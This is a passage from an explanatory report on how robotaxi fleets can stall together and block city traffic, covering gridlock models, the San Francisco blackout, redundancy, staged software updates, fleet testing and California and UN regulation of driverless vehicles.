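until every road is full. With one road blocked and 100 cars stopped, five roads are out of use and 28% of trips are affected. With 500 cars stopped, the share is 74%. The jam grows slowly at first and then much faster, because each stopped car makes it more likely that the next driver will have to stop too. In the simulation, a single permanent blockage eventually filled the whole grid.

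Vivek also applied this method to Boston, using mobile phone records of morning rush-hour trips. Almost 80% of the fastest routes passed through 5% of the city's junctions. When he closed the most used junctions, stopped cars filled half the city's road space within two to four hours.

That is a worst case. The closures were targeted and nobody removed them. Drivers in the model also kept to their usual fastest routes and kept setting out at the rush-hour rate, whereas many real people would hear about the jam and stay at home. The result still gives a city an idea of how long it has to act. Two hours is enough to warn drivers and send police officers to the busiest junctions, if someone recognises early that the separate jams have one cause.

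### A game between a fleet and its attackers

A fleet can fail its customers even if the rest of the traffic keeps moving. *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (Shah and Nagaraja, 2019) studied driverless delivery vehicles in ten cities. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what an opponent chooses. The attacker chose where to place a limited number of units that could stop a passing vehicle, and each vehicle chose a route. Both sides could change their approach in later rounds.

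The researchers had records of real courier trips only for London and Beijing. For the other eight cities, they placed journeys like London's on local street maps. They assumed each stopped vehicle lost ten minutes.

When vehicles always took the shortest route, about 30 attacking units made 80% to 100% of deliveries late in most cities. In Chicago, where the grid offers many similar routes, about 60% were late. Adding randomness to the routes roughly halved the failure rate in most cities. It also lengthened some working days, and a well-coordinated attacker could adapt to it. In many cities, at least 20% to 50% of deliveries were still late.

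If every car in a fleet uses the same rule to choose its route, an attacker who understands the rule can predict where the cars will be. Human taxi drivers are harder to predict because they have their own favourite streets and habits, though they become easier to predict if they all follow the same navigation app.

The study measured late parcels in a simulation without congestion, so it doesn't show that 30 attackers could gridlock a city. A ten-minute recovery also looks optimistic, because some people in San Francisco waited much longer for stalled robotaxis to move. On the other hand, the simulated vehicles didn't share where they had been stopped. A robotaxi company would see several cars stop in the same place and could reroute the others within minutes.

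### How large a share of traffic is a real fleet?

Current robotaxi fleets are much too small to reach the Manhattan threshold of 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane across a whole city. San Francisco has about 1,400 kilometres of streets, or 2,800 kilometres of lane if they average two lanes, so reaching the threshold would take about 36,000 stopped cars. Bloomberg estimated Waymo's fleet there at just over 1,200 cars in September 2026. If they all stopped at once, there would be about 0.4 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, a thirtieth of the threshold.

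Crowded districts would have more cars per kilometre than the city-wide average, however. If half of the 1,200 cars were on the busiest tenth of the streets, there would be about two per kilometre of lane, a sixth of the threshold. If the local fleet grew fivefold, in line with Waymo's reported national plan, the same concentration would give nearly 11 per kilometre, close to the threshold. These figures are rough, and the threshold comes from a model of a different city, but they suggest that a breakdown that is practically impossible across the whole city could become possible in some districts as the fleet grows.

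A fleet's share of the vehicles moving in one district in one hour is therefore a better measure of this risk than the fleet's size. That share will be highest late at night or after a concert, when many people want a ride and few have driven. Robotaxis from different companies should count as one fleet if they depend on the same software, mobile network or remote staff.

The blackout of December 2025 also shows that serious harm begins far below the percolation threshold, the point at which nobody can cross the city. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area over the course of the day. If that area contained a third of the city's streets, there would have been fewer than one car per kilometre of lane even if all of them had been there at once and stopped. They still delayed an ambulance and fire crews, because a single car can close a narrow street that an emergency vehicle needs, even when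 other routes across the city are open.

Ordinary cars with an internet connection far outnumber robotaxis. In 2021, Vivek cited an estimate that 20% of American vehicles could connect to the internet. They come from many manufacturers, so one flaw would not reach all of them, but a flaw in a popular brand could affect more cars in one city than a robotaxi company operates nationwide. For now, remotely disabled human-driven cars could more plausibly reach the shares of stopped vehicles in the Manhattan model than a stalled robotaxi fleet could.

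### Do human drivers clear the road faster?

After an ordinary breakdown, a human driver is probably more likely than an automated vehicle to get the car out of traffic. A driver whose engine dies can often roll to the side, and a passer-by can help push. TxDOT's *Traffic Incidents* gives planning figures for Texas motorways in which 75.4% of incidents close only the shoulder and 19.6% close one lane. The Highway Capacity Manual estimates that a two-lane motorway keeps 95% of its capacity if the stopped vehicle reaches the shoulder, but only 35% if it blocks a lane. City streets often have no shoulder, so the human advantage may be smaller there.

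A direct comparison would require knowing how long stopped robotaxis stay in a lane, which Waymo has declined to disclose for the blackout. That duration matters because the average number of cars standing still at any moment equals the number of stops per hour multiplied by the average length of a stop in hours. During the blackout, there were 1,593 stops in 11 hours, or about 145 an hour.

| If the average stop lasted | Cars standing still at any moment, on average |
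|---|---|
| 2 minutes, the minimum | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 24 |
| 30 minutes | 72 |

If human drivers had hesitated just as often but for 15 seconds each time, on average fewer than one would have been standing still at any given moment. How quickly vehicles recover can therefore matter as much as how often they fail.

Human-driven cars have a greater advantage over automated ones when many working cars stop at once, because each already has a driver, while a company has to send crews to its automated cars. If a crew needs half an hour per car, including travel, ten crews would clear 20 cars an hour and need 50 hours to clear 1,000. A software command that restarts the cars could clear most of them far sooner, but only if the connection works and the cars have somewhere to go.

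Human drivers lose much of this advantage if the car won't move. A driver may be unable to push a heavy car with an electronic parking brake, and after a crash the driver may be injured or waiting for the police. People also make jams worse by entering junctions they can't leave. A robotaxi programmed to wait until its exit is clear would help prevent spillback, as long as it doesn't then wait for someone to confirm that it may go.

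### A stopped fleet in an evacuation

An evacuation uses up most of the spare capacity that normally keeps a stopped car from causing a jam. Suppose a road with two outbound lanes can carry 4,000 vehicles an hour out of a threatened area, and the evacuation needs all of that capacity. By the manual's estimates, one robotaxi stopped in a lane would cut the flow to 1,400, holding back 2,600 vehicles in an hour, while one on the shoulder would cut it to 3,800, holding back 200. There may be no parallel road, so the percolation threshold for a city with many routes is a poor guide to the risk in a town with two.

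The conditions would also be hard for the cars. Smoke or floodwater can put them outside their operational design domain, and police officers may direct traffic the wrong way along a closed carriageway. Traffic lights may be out, and the mobile network may be overloaded just when the cars need help from remote staff. Many robotaxis could then stop on the same road for the same reason, and a recovery crew would have to drive towards the danger, against the traffic, to reach them.

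A company can avoid this by parking its cars off the road before the evacuation begins, but people who don't own a car may be counting on them. A working robotaxi can make several trips and return empty to a place where no taxi driver would go. Whether the fleet should keep running depends on how much warning there is. With a day's notice of a hurricane, it could carry people out early and then withdraw. In a fast-moving fire, a city would probably do better to use buses with human drivers and keep the robotaxis off the escape routes.

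Human drivers can also block roads in an emergency. In January 2025, people fleeing the Palisades fire in Los Angeles abandoned their cars in stationary traffic and continued on foot, and a bulldozer had to push the cars aside so that fire engines could pass. Leaving was sensible for each driver, but the abandoned cars blocked the road just as a stalled fleet would. There are no public reports of a robotaxi fleet stalling on escape routes during a mass evacuation.

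## Designing vehicles and fleets that do not all stop at once

A robotaxi company can limit the harm from a shared failure by making each car better at detecting errors and getting off the road by itself. It can also arrange updates, servers and dispatch so that one fault reaches fewer cars.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of sensor | Errors from one blinded or fooled sensor | Objects that every sensor misses, bad decisions | Hardware and computing power |
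| Plausibility checks | Readings that contradict the map or another sensor | Errors that all the sources share | False alarms |
| Backup brakes, steering, power and computer | Failure of a single part | A fault in software that both computers run | Money and weight |
| Leaving the lane without a network | Roads blocked by a lost link or slow answers | Streets with no free kerb | Some risk while the car is moving |
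| Staged updates with rollback | Faults that show quickly | Dormant faults that need a rare trigger | Slower security patches |
| Separate servers and keys | One failure or stolen key reaching every car | Whatever the groups still share | Duplicate systems, a slower recall |
| Early alerts | Hours of delay before anyone reacts | Sudden events | Withdrawals for nothing |
| Dispatch limits | More cars entering a jam | Cars already inside it | Lost rides |

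### What cameras and lidar both miss

Companies fit vehicles with several kinds of sensor because they expect each kind to fail in different conditions. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how far this is true. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same recorded street scenes and noted which of 187,544 objects each found.

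The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects, the lidar detector missed 39.8%, and 31% were missed by both. If the misses were independent, the overlap would have been 0.536 × 0.398, or 21%. The correlation between the misses was about 0.4.

Many of these objects were hard for any sensor to detect because they were far away or partly hidden. Within 10 metres, both detectors missed 5.2% of objects, compared with 2.9% if the misses were independent, and the correlation fell to about 0.16. A second sensor therefore helps a good deal at close range, but less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest. These rates are a poor guide to how often robotaxis miss objects, because robotaxis carry more sensors and see each object many times as they approach it. A second sensor also doesn't remove the weaknesses that cars in a fleet share, since if both sensors in one car miss an object, those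 in the next car probably will too.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined two end-to-end driving models in simulated near-crash situations. In about 96% of each model's collisions, the software had already detected the threat. Better sensing would not have prevented most of these crashes, because the models erred in choosing what to do.

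### Checks that end in a stop

A plausibility check compares a reading with something it should agree with, such as the map, another sensor or the laws of motion. A car can't jump ten metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so a position reading that shows such a jump must be wrong. These checks cost little to add because they are mostly software. It is harder to decide what the car should do when a check fails.

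Older safety systems have handled disagreement between two programs in two ways. The Airbus A310 airliner has two separate programs to control its slats and flaps, the moving surfaces on its wings. If their results differ too much, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between their results turned the lights red.

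If every robotaxi in a fleet is designed to stop whenever its sources of information disagree, a single fault could stop them all at once. For example, if a faulty map update moved every lane by a metre, each car's cameras would contradict its map at about the same time. Stopping is sensible on a railway, where trains can wait on their own track, but a better response for a robotaxi is to slow down, ignore the doubtful source and drive on using the other sources until it can park.

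### Backup for brakes, steering and computers

Fail-operational hardware keeps working safely, perhaps at reduced performance, after a part fails. How much must keep working depends on the fault. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes faults after which a vehicle should keep driving in a degraded way from those after which it only has to reach a minimal risk condition. A robotaxi that has lost one side camera might finish its trip slowly, whereas one that has lost its main computer needs only enough backup to park.

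*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, cites Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot as an example of a production system with redundant braking and steering. The review describes redundancy as the most robust approach, but also heavy and expensive.

A backup helps less if it can fail for the same reason as the original. If a car's main computer and its identical backup each fail once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If a tenth of each computer's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a software fault, they fail together about once in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have a double failure every two or three days instead of about once every seven years.

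The backup computer should therefore run different software. It can also be much simpler, since it doesn't have to drive across the city. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that sources differ on whether the automated driving system itself or a separate system should perform the final manoeuvre. A separate system seems better for a fleet, because a faulty release of the main software wouldn't affect it.

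### Leaving the lane without a network

To park without help, a car needs a path to a suitable stopping place. It can store a short path to the nearest one and update it every few seconds while everything is working, so that the path is still available if the main computer or the connection fails.

A car that loses drive power at 60 km/h on a level road can roll for several hundred metres, which is often far enough to reach a shoulder if its steering and brakes have their own power supply. The main danger is other traffic. According to the review of contingency planning, a safe-stop manoeuvre can itself cause a collision if other road users don't behave as expected.

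Stopping outside the traffic lane also reduces the load on remote staff. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a car stopped on the hard shoulder poses a risk only slightly above the accepted level, so a remote operator can leave it there for the time being. If the car is in a lane, the operator may have to choose between leaving it in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. When a hundred cars stop at once, those on the shoulder can wait their turn for help, but each one in traffic needs an urgent decision.

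City streets may have no shoulder and no free kerb space. Cars with the same software will also tend to choose the same gap, so the second to arrive may block the lane beside the first. A company could reduce this problem by assigning cars in the same district different stopping places in advance and storing the locations on board, though it would have to find or reserve enough places.

### Programs that fail on the same tests

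If shared software is the weakness, an obvious remedy is to have several teams write it separately, which engineers call N-version programming. Three programs receive the same input, and the system uses the majority output. Suppose each program is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in only about three cases in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification, which described how to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

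Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would be about 127 such inputs if the programs failed independently. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but some students checked for only one of the two.

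The experiment has limits. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines, far fewer than a robotaxi's software. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The systems wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same geometric error. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

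Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the 387 comes from one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, and a vote easily removes such an outlier. About a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, about 416 times each on average, mostly because two or three members shared an error.

Programs written by separate teams protect well against one team's mistake, but poorly against a misunderstanding that several teams share, and even less against a bad rule in the specification. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars requested confirmation at dark signals because the company had designed them to. If three teams had each written a program to follow that instruction, all three programs would have requested confirmation.

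### Do different driving models make the same mistakes?

Modern driving software learns from data, so two companies' models may differ more than two students' programs, or less if they were trained on similar data. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared object detectors on images from a driving simulator. They measured the share of cases, counting both real objects and false detections, in which at least one model was right.

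One model from the widely used YOLO family scored 80.6% alone. Adding a newer YOLO model raised this to 85.5%, while adding FCOS, a model with a different design, raised it to 92.2%. With five different models, at least one was right in 95.6% of cases, but all five were right in only 62.8%. In the roughly one-third of cases where only some models were right, the software must still decide which model's answer to use.

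*HiBug2* (2025) looked instead at the kinds of picture on which models do worst. It reports that these overlapped between models by 86% on average for object detectors, but by only 31% for models that classify whole images. It suggests that some objects are hard to detect whichever model is used.

Complete driving systems can share failures too. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tested eight driving systems and found that three failed to move in some lane-change tests. A fleet that mixed those three would still have had cars stopped in similar places.

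A company can also run different software in different cars, instead of combining it in each car. If half the fleet runs version A and half runs version B, a fault in one version stops at most half the cars. Partial stoppages become more frequent because either version can fail, but the trade is worthwhile because doubling the number of stopped cars more than doubles the jam. However, the company has to maintain and test both versions, and each gets only half the driving experience. Running the newest release alongside the previous one is cheaper and already happens during a staged update, but the two releases will share most of their faults.

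### A fault in 40 cars instead of 4,000

In a staged update, a company installs new software on a few cars, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If the first stage is 1% of a 4,000-vehicle fleet, a faulty release reaches 40 cars instead of all of them, provided the fault appears before the next stage.

If a fault stops each car with probability q on any day, and the stops are independent, the chance that at least one of n cars stops within d days is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵈ. The table compares two options for the first stage, each lasting three days. Its last row assumes a fault that appears only during a blackout, which happens on one random day a year and affects every car in the test.

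| How often the fault stops a car | Chance that 40 cars reveal it | Chance that 400 cars reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 days | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 100 days | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 1,000 days | 11% | 70% |
| Only in a blackout, one day a year | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Missing a fault that stops each car once in 1,000 days is tolerable, because it would stop about four cars a day across the whole fleet, scattered over several cities. The blackout fault is far more dangerous, because it stops no cars for months and then stops every car in the affected area. The company can find it in the first stage only by waiting longer, not by adding cars. It would have to wait about eight months for an even chance of seeing a blackout, so simulating one is much quicker.

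Google's cloud services failed in this way on 12 June 2025. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), engineers had released new code region by region without trouble because nothing triggered the faulty part. Then someone entered a policy change with blank fields. The system copied it around the world within seconds, and the software in every region read it and crashed repeatedly. Google said that a feature flag, a switch that turns on new code for a few users at a time, would have exposed the fault in staging (ITPro, *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*).

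A robotaxi company sends its cars similar data whenever it closes a street or marks a blackout region, so data updates, like software updates, should go out in stages. If 40 cars received a change five minutes before the rest, a fault that stopped cars immediately would affect only those 40. The cars should also reject incomplete data and keep the last version that worked.

Rollback, the return to a previous software version stored in the car, works best if the car does it automatically when the new version fails to start, because a car that has lost its connection can't receive instructions. Rollback doesn't help if the old version contains the same dormant fault. It can also restore a security flaw that the update had fixed, so the company has to block versions with known flaws, which leaves fewer to fall back on.

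### When a security patch cannot wait

Releasing a patch slowly is risky if attackers already know about the flaw. Waymo took 13 days in June 2026 to update the cars in its construction-zone recall. Suppose a slow release also takes 13 days, and installing the patch on every car at once has a 1 in 200 chance of stopping the fleet. If an attack would do the same harm, the quick release is better once the chance of an attack exceeds about 1 in 2,600 a day. Nobody knows either probability accurately, but the comparison shows why a flaw that criminals are already using calls for a faster release than one a researcher has reported privately.

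A company can often avoid the choice by first blocking access to the flaw. It might switch off the vulnerable function or close the route through its servers within hours, then release the repair in stages. Passengers lose the function in the meantime, much as Waymo's passengers lost motorway trips for more than five weeks.

### Splitting up the fleet

Suppose 4,000 cars depend on one server system that fails once a year. If the company splits the cars into four groups with separate systems, each as reliable as the original, there will be about four failures a year, each stopping 1,000 cars. The average number of stopped cars stays the same, but more than 1,000 will stop at once only if two or more systems are down at the same time.

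The company also has to decide how to divide its cars among the four groups. If each group serves one city, the failure of a group's server stops every car in that city. If every city has an equal mix of the four groups, the same failure stops a quarter of the cars in each city. Mixing is probably better for traffic, because lightly blocked streets recover more easily, but several cities then need recovery crews on the same day.

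Separate keys limit attacks in the same way. If each group accepts only commands signed with its own key, someone who steals one key can send commands only to that group. The company can also require a second employee to approve any order that stops more than, say, 50 cars. This would delay a real emergency recall, so someone who can approve it within minutes has to be on duty.

The groups can still fail together if something they share fails. Google's regions ran separately, but they had the same code and received the same data. Similarly, four server systems that share a login service, a supplier or a mobile network may all stop when that shared part fails.

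### Alerts and dispatch limits

A company can react to a shared failure before it spreads if it notices an unusual pattern early, as Waymo now tries to do with its alert for dark-signal requests. The threshold for such an alert has to allow for clusters, because one broken signal can make every passing car send a request. If a city normally produced ten independent requests an hour, 25 or more would occur in an hour by chance only about once in two and a half years. Clustered requests would reach 25 more often, causing more false alarms. Counting dark signals instead of requests would avoid most of these false alarms.

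Someone also has to act on the alert. Waymo told California's regulator that it has incident managers on duty at all hours and more than 100 specialists it can call. A dispatch limit can take effect sooner, because the software can automatically stop sending cars into a district where several have stalled.

Suppose 200 cars are in the district at any time and each stays for half an hour on average. If no more cars enter, about 74 will be left after half an hour and 27 after an hour, as long as traffic is still moving. Once the cars are stuck, keeping more cars out only stops the jam from getting worse.

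Residents lose their rides while the limit is in force, possibly on a day when trains have stopped too. A low threshold also makes it easier for pranksters or attackers to force the service out of a district by faking a disturbance. A company could reduce both problems by limiting new arrivals first and suspending the service only if the stalls continue.

### Caution at one junction, gridlock across a city

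Whether Waymo should have kept its confirmation check during the blackout depends on how many crashes the check prevents, which is not publicly known. If skipping it causes one extra crash per 50,000 crossings, there would have been about a one in seven chance of an extra crash over the roughly 7,000 crossings that day. That risk seems worth accepting for clear roads and faster ambulances. If skipping it causes one extra crash per 1,000 crossings, there would have been about seven extra crashes, and a jam might be preferable.

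Cars can also take precautions before they enter a junction, so that they are less likely to block it. A car that detects an unlit traffic signal from 100 metres away can request advice as it approaches. If no answer arrives in time, it can take its turn slowly, turn onto another road or park, depending on what its sensors detect. The software then has a rule for late answers as well as refusals, and the car waits in the junction only as a last resort.

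### Letting firefighters move the car

When a robotaxi blocks a street, firefighters may be the people nearest to it. A manual override lets them switch off the automated system and move the car themselves, and it is the only defence that still works when the company's servers and hotline have both failed.

An override also gives thieves and pranksters a way to take control. *Automated vehicles* gives high priority to preventing malicious and accidental use of the controls, since a passenger who knocks the steering wheel should not switch off the automated system by mistake. A company could require remote approval for every override, but firefighters would wait in the same queue as everyone else. A permanent code for the whole fleet would work offline, but anyone who learned it could use it on every car.

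A digital pass that expires after a day is a reasonable compromise. The fire department would load it onto its devices each morning, and the car could check the pass's signature without a connection. The company could also limit the override to 5 km/h. At that speed, a car could move 20 metres in about 15 seconds, far enough to let a fire engine through but of little use to a thief. But the company would have to manage passes for every emergency service in its area, and a car with failed steering would still need a tow truck.

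### Testing for failures that have not happened

Driving more miles is a poor way to test these defences. If an event hasn't happened in T years, we can be 95% confident that it happens, on average, less than about three times every T years. Each year, a fleet of 4,000 cars provides 4,000 car-years of evidence about single-car faults, but only one year of evidence about a server they all share. To show with the same confidence that the server stops the fleet less than once in ten years, the company would need about 30 years without a stoppage.

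NASA researchers Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, when the required failure rates are extremely low, experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently.

Companies therefore have to cause the failures themselves, a method called fault injection. Engineers might cut a car's connection, delay the answers from remote assistance or send a map with blank fields, and then watch what happens. They can start with one car in a simulator, where failures are harmless and repeatable.

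Choosing difficult cases makes such tests more informative. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a method that alters traffic scenes to make them more dangerous while leaving the driver a way to avoid a crash. A simple planner failed in 8% of the altered scenes and 1% of the originals. The failure rates of two learned planners rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. However, according to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, an autopilot can pass a test and then fail it when someone rotates the whole scene on the map.

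Testing one car at a time can't show whether a fleet will queue for help from remote staff or jam the road outside a depot. A fleet-scale simulation has to include the cars, other traffic, the mobile network, remote staff and recovery crews. To keep it manageable, engineers can replace each car's full software with a simple model that stops as often, and for as long, as the real car did in detailed tests. Defences also need testing at this scale. In Shah and Nagaraja's simulation of delivery fleets, a routing strategy meant to protect the fleet did worse in some cases than no strategy.

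A simulation's results depend on its assumptions, so the company should first check that the simulation reproduces a known failure. Waymo could replay the December blackout with 829 cars and the staff who were on duty, and see whether the model produces about 1,593 stops. It could then add the blackout marking, a dispatch limit or a rule for late answers, and compare the results.

Real drills can test the parts that a simulation gets wrong. On a closed road or at a quiet hour, with staff nearby, a company could cut the connection to a group of cars and count how many get out of the lane. If all 40 cars in a drill succeed, up to about 7% could still fail in a real outage. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 successes without a failure. Those tests would have to cover different streets and traffic conditions, because 300 cars parking at the same empty kerb would test only one situation.

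## Rules, audits and emergency plans

A company can run such drills on its own, but a city learns the results only if the company chooses to share them or a rule requires it to. Most existing rules deal with one vehicle at a time, for example whether it obeyed a red light or whether its software is genuine. Fewer rules cover a whole fleet, and several of California's took effect only in July 2026.

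### What the UN regulations require

United Nations Regulations 155 and 156 are the main international rules on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates. The European Union has required new vehicle types to comply with both regulations since July 2022, and all new vehicles since July 2024. Under Regulation 155, an authority audits how a manufacturer finds and manages security risks, then issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The authority also checks each vehicle type. The manufacturer must keep watching for attacks after selling the cars and report to the authority at least once a year.

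The regulation's list of threats includes attacks through a manufacturer's servers and the loss of a service that vehicles need from them, so it covers some of the ways a disturbance can reach a whole fleet. To pass, a manufacturer must show that it has assessed and reduced these risks, but it does not have to show how many cars would stop in one city if a server failed. It is also unclear how much of a robotaxi company's dispatch system and remote staff such an audit would cover, since they are not part of any vehicle.

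Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect updates against tampering and to check their effects on approved systems. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. This requirement protects individual cars well, but the regulation doesn't limit how many cars may receive an update on the same day. If a faulty update with a genuine signature reached a company's entire fleet of 4,000 cars, each car could meet the requirement by staying parked, leaving the company with no cars in service.

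The United States applies neither regulation. Manufacturers there certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and recalls deal with defects afterwards. China has its own mandatory standards on both subjects, which have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

### California's rules in December 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless cars may use the state's roads. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the new rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The rules also implement AB 1777, a state law on how driverless cars deal with the police and emergency services. Some provisions took effect at once, and the DMV is phasing in others.

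The emergency provisions have been in force since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. From that date, according to a California Legislature bill analysis, companies must keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials, and each car must have a two-way voice link so that officials beside it can speak to a remote operator.

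Since the same day, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). Each notice concerns one car, so someone at the DMV would have to compare notices to find a fault that several cars share. Thirty notices for the same error on one evening would be good evidence of such a fault.

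| Duty or power | Status in December 2026 | What it governs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a traffic violation | In force since 1 July | One car's behaviour | Whether other cars made the same error |
| Two-way voice link in the car | In force since 1 July | Contact with one stopped car | Who comes to fetch it |
| Answering emergency officials within 30 seconds | In force since 1 July | The company's hotline | How soon a crew arrives |
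| Emergency zones | In force since 1 July | Every car in or near the zone | Cars that can't move |
| Standards for remote staff | Adopted in April | Licences, permits and training | How many people are on duty |
| Limits on fleet size, location, speed or weather | Adopted in April | The whole fleet | When the DMV will impose them |

The rules on remote staff seem the least suited to a fleet failure. Better training may improve their answers, but well-trained staff can still receive more requests than they can handle. The DMV's summary doesn't mention a minimum number of staff.

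### Would these rules have helped in the blackout?

If Waymo had followed the 30-second rule and answered each of the 31 calls from San Francisco's emergency dispatchers in that time, the dispatchers would have waited at most about 15 minutes in total, instead of most of two hours and 36 minutes.

Obeying the rule should also take few hotline staff, provided they have no other work. The calls totaled 156 minutes over about five hours, so an average of roughly half a call was in progress at any time. If calls arrive at random, three people could answer about 99 in 100 of them immediately. Five could do the same even if all 31 calls came within two hours. An earthquake would require more people because several counties would be calling at once.

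Under the rule on emergency zones, local officials can send companies an electronic order to keep out of an area, and each company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in two minutes, which is enough to leave a zone a few blocks wide if the streets are clear. At the Grant Avenue fire in December, a prompt order might have cleared the street if the Waymo car blocking it could still drive, but it would probably have made no difference if the car was waiting for an answer from remote staff.

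Declaring an emergency zone also sends every fleet in the area an order to leave, so companies have to check who sent it. Someone with a stolen official login could empty a district of robotaxis. That would do less harm than a false order to stop, because the cars would drive away, but several hundred cars leaving by the same few streets could cause a jam.

### San Francisco asks for emergency plans

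SFMTA asked California's Public Utilities Commission to go further and work with the DMV on five requirements. Companies would have to:

- write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and based on how the cars performed in real emergencies
- consult the public agencies that the plans affect
- give local authorities the number, length and location of stoppage events when they ask
- test the plans with those agencies, in discussions and, where an agency asks for it, on the road
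- update the plans when the fleet or its area grows.

The agency wants these duties to grow with the fleet because it believes the risk to the whole system grows too. It was more interested in preparing for a larger fleet or a worse disaster than in settling how much of December's trouble was Waymo's fault. A major earthquake could start fires and destroy roads, and companies would have to get their cars off evacuation routes quickly. The city has found companies most cooperative when they are waiting for a permit, so it also wants cooperation to be compulsory.

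Two weeks before San Francisco filed these requests, Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue to address in this proceeding. Waymo argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and that it had already made improvements.

Waymo's argument is weaker because the problem was not limited to dark signals. Marking a blackout region deals with the fault at dark signals, but the hotline had also failed in June 2025, when there was no blackout, and Waymo's cars jammed the Presidio in July 2026 for other reasons. In all these events, many cars needed help from people at the same time. An emergency plan would address that problem whatever caused it.

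### Who may see the stoppage data?

Companies already send the commission detailed reports on stoppages, but Waymo claims its reports are confidential. It made the same claim about its blackout data at a conference on 9 January 2026. Three weeks later it released the total number of stops, 1,593, but said this did not waive its confidentiality claims over its quarterly reports. San Francisco therefore knows how many stops there were, but not how long each one lasted or whether it was near a fire station.

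Waymo says the records need expert review. The city answers that its staff and the company should review them together, since planners often base exercises on a review of something that went wrong.

A robotaxi company could reasonably want to keep some of this secret. Competitors might use detailed records to find where its software performs poorly, and attackers might use them to find which streets are easiest to block. But anyone on the pavement can see a stopped car and time it, so there is little reason to keep the location and length of each stop secret. If the commission is worried about attackers, it could give emergency planners the full records and publish figures for each district later. The DMV's new rules also require companies to report immobilised vehicles, which may eventually give the city some of the information it wants.

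### What the commission decided

The commission has not ordered any of the five requirements. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, deals with exemptions, suspended permits, airports and new types of vehicle. It contains no order on emergency plans, joint exercises or the release of stoppage data. The commissioners voted 5–0 on 3 December to approve a decision on the same subjects, according to IT之家's *加州全票通过决议* (2026).

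Cities gain a little from the decision. More companies have to disclose where, when and in what weather their cars may drive, but not how many they will send. A company that wants to use a new type of vehicle for driverless rides also has to update its passenger safety plan. The commission could then ask how a firefighter would move a car without a steering wheel, but the proposal doesn't require it to.

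The proposal left the proceeding open, so the commission can still take up emergency planning. Meanwhile, the fleet is growing. In August, Waymo announced that the commission had approved its service in 18 counties, including Sacramento and San Diego for the first time (Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*, 2026). San Francisco had warned that the best time to get a company's cooperation is while its permit is pending, and this permit has now been approved. Local officials and ride-hail drivers have asked the commission to give cities control instead (KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*).

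City control would help with local hazards, since city officials know which streets fire engines need. It would do little about servers and software that a company shares across many cities. It seems better for the state to set a rule for those shared systems and for cities to test it in local exercises.

Some emergency planning is going ahead voluntarily. At the March hearing, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo and the city's agencies to join a project with neighbouring Contra Costa County, which will use a federal grant to develop emergency protocols and plans, according to SFCTA. Waymo could leave the project, however, and at the same hearing it declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars.

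### Planning for a lost network and too few staff

Smith and his fellow legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that assume several failures at once: streets that have changed drastically, no communications, too few remote assistants and recovery crews, and roads blocked by automated vehicles. They also want planners to consider what happens if many people have come to depend on robotaxis and can't get one.

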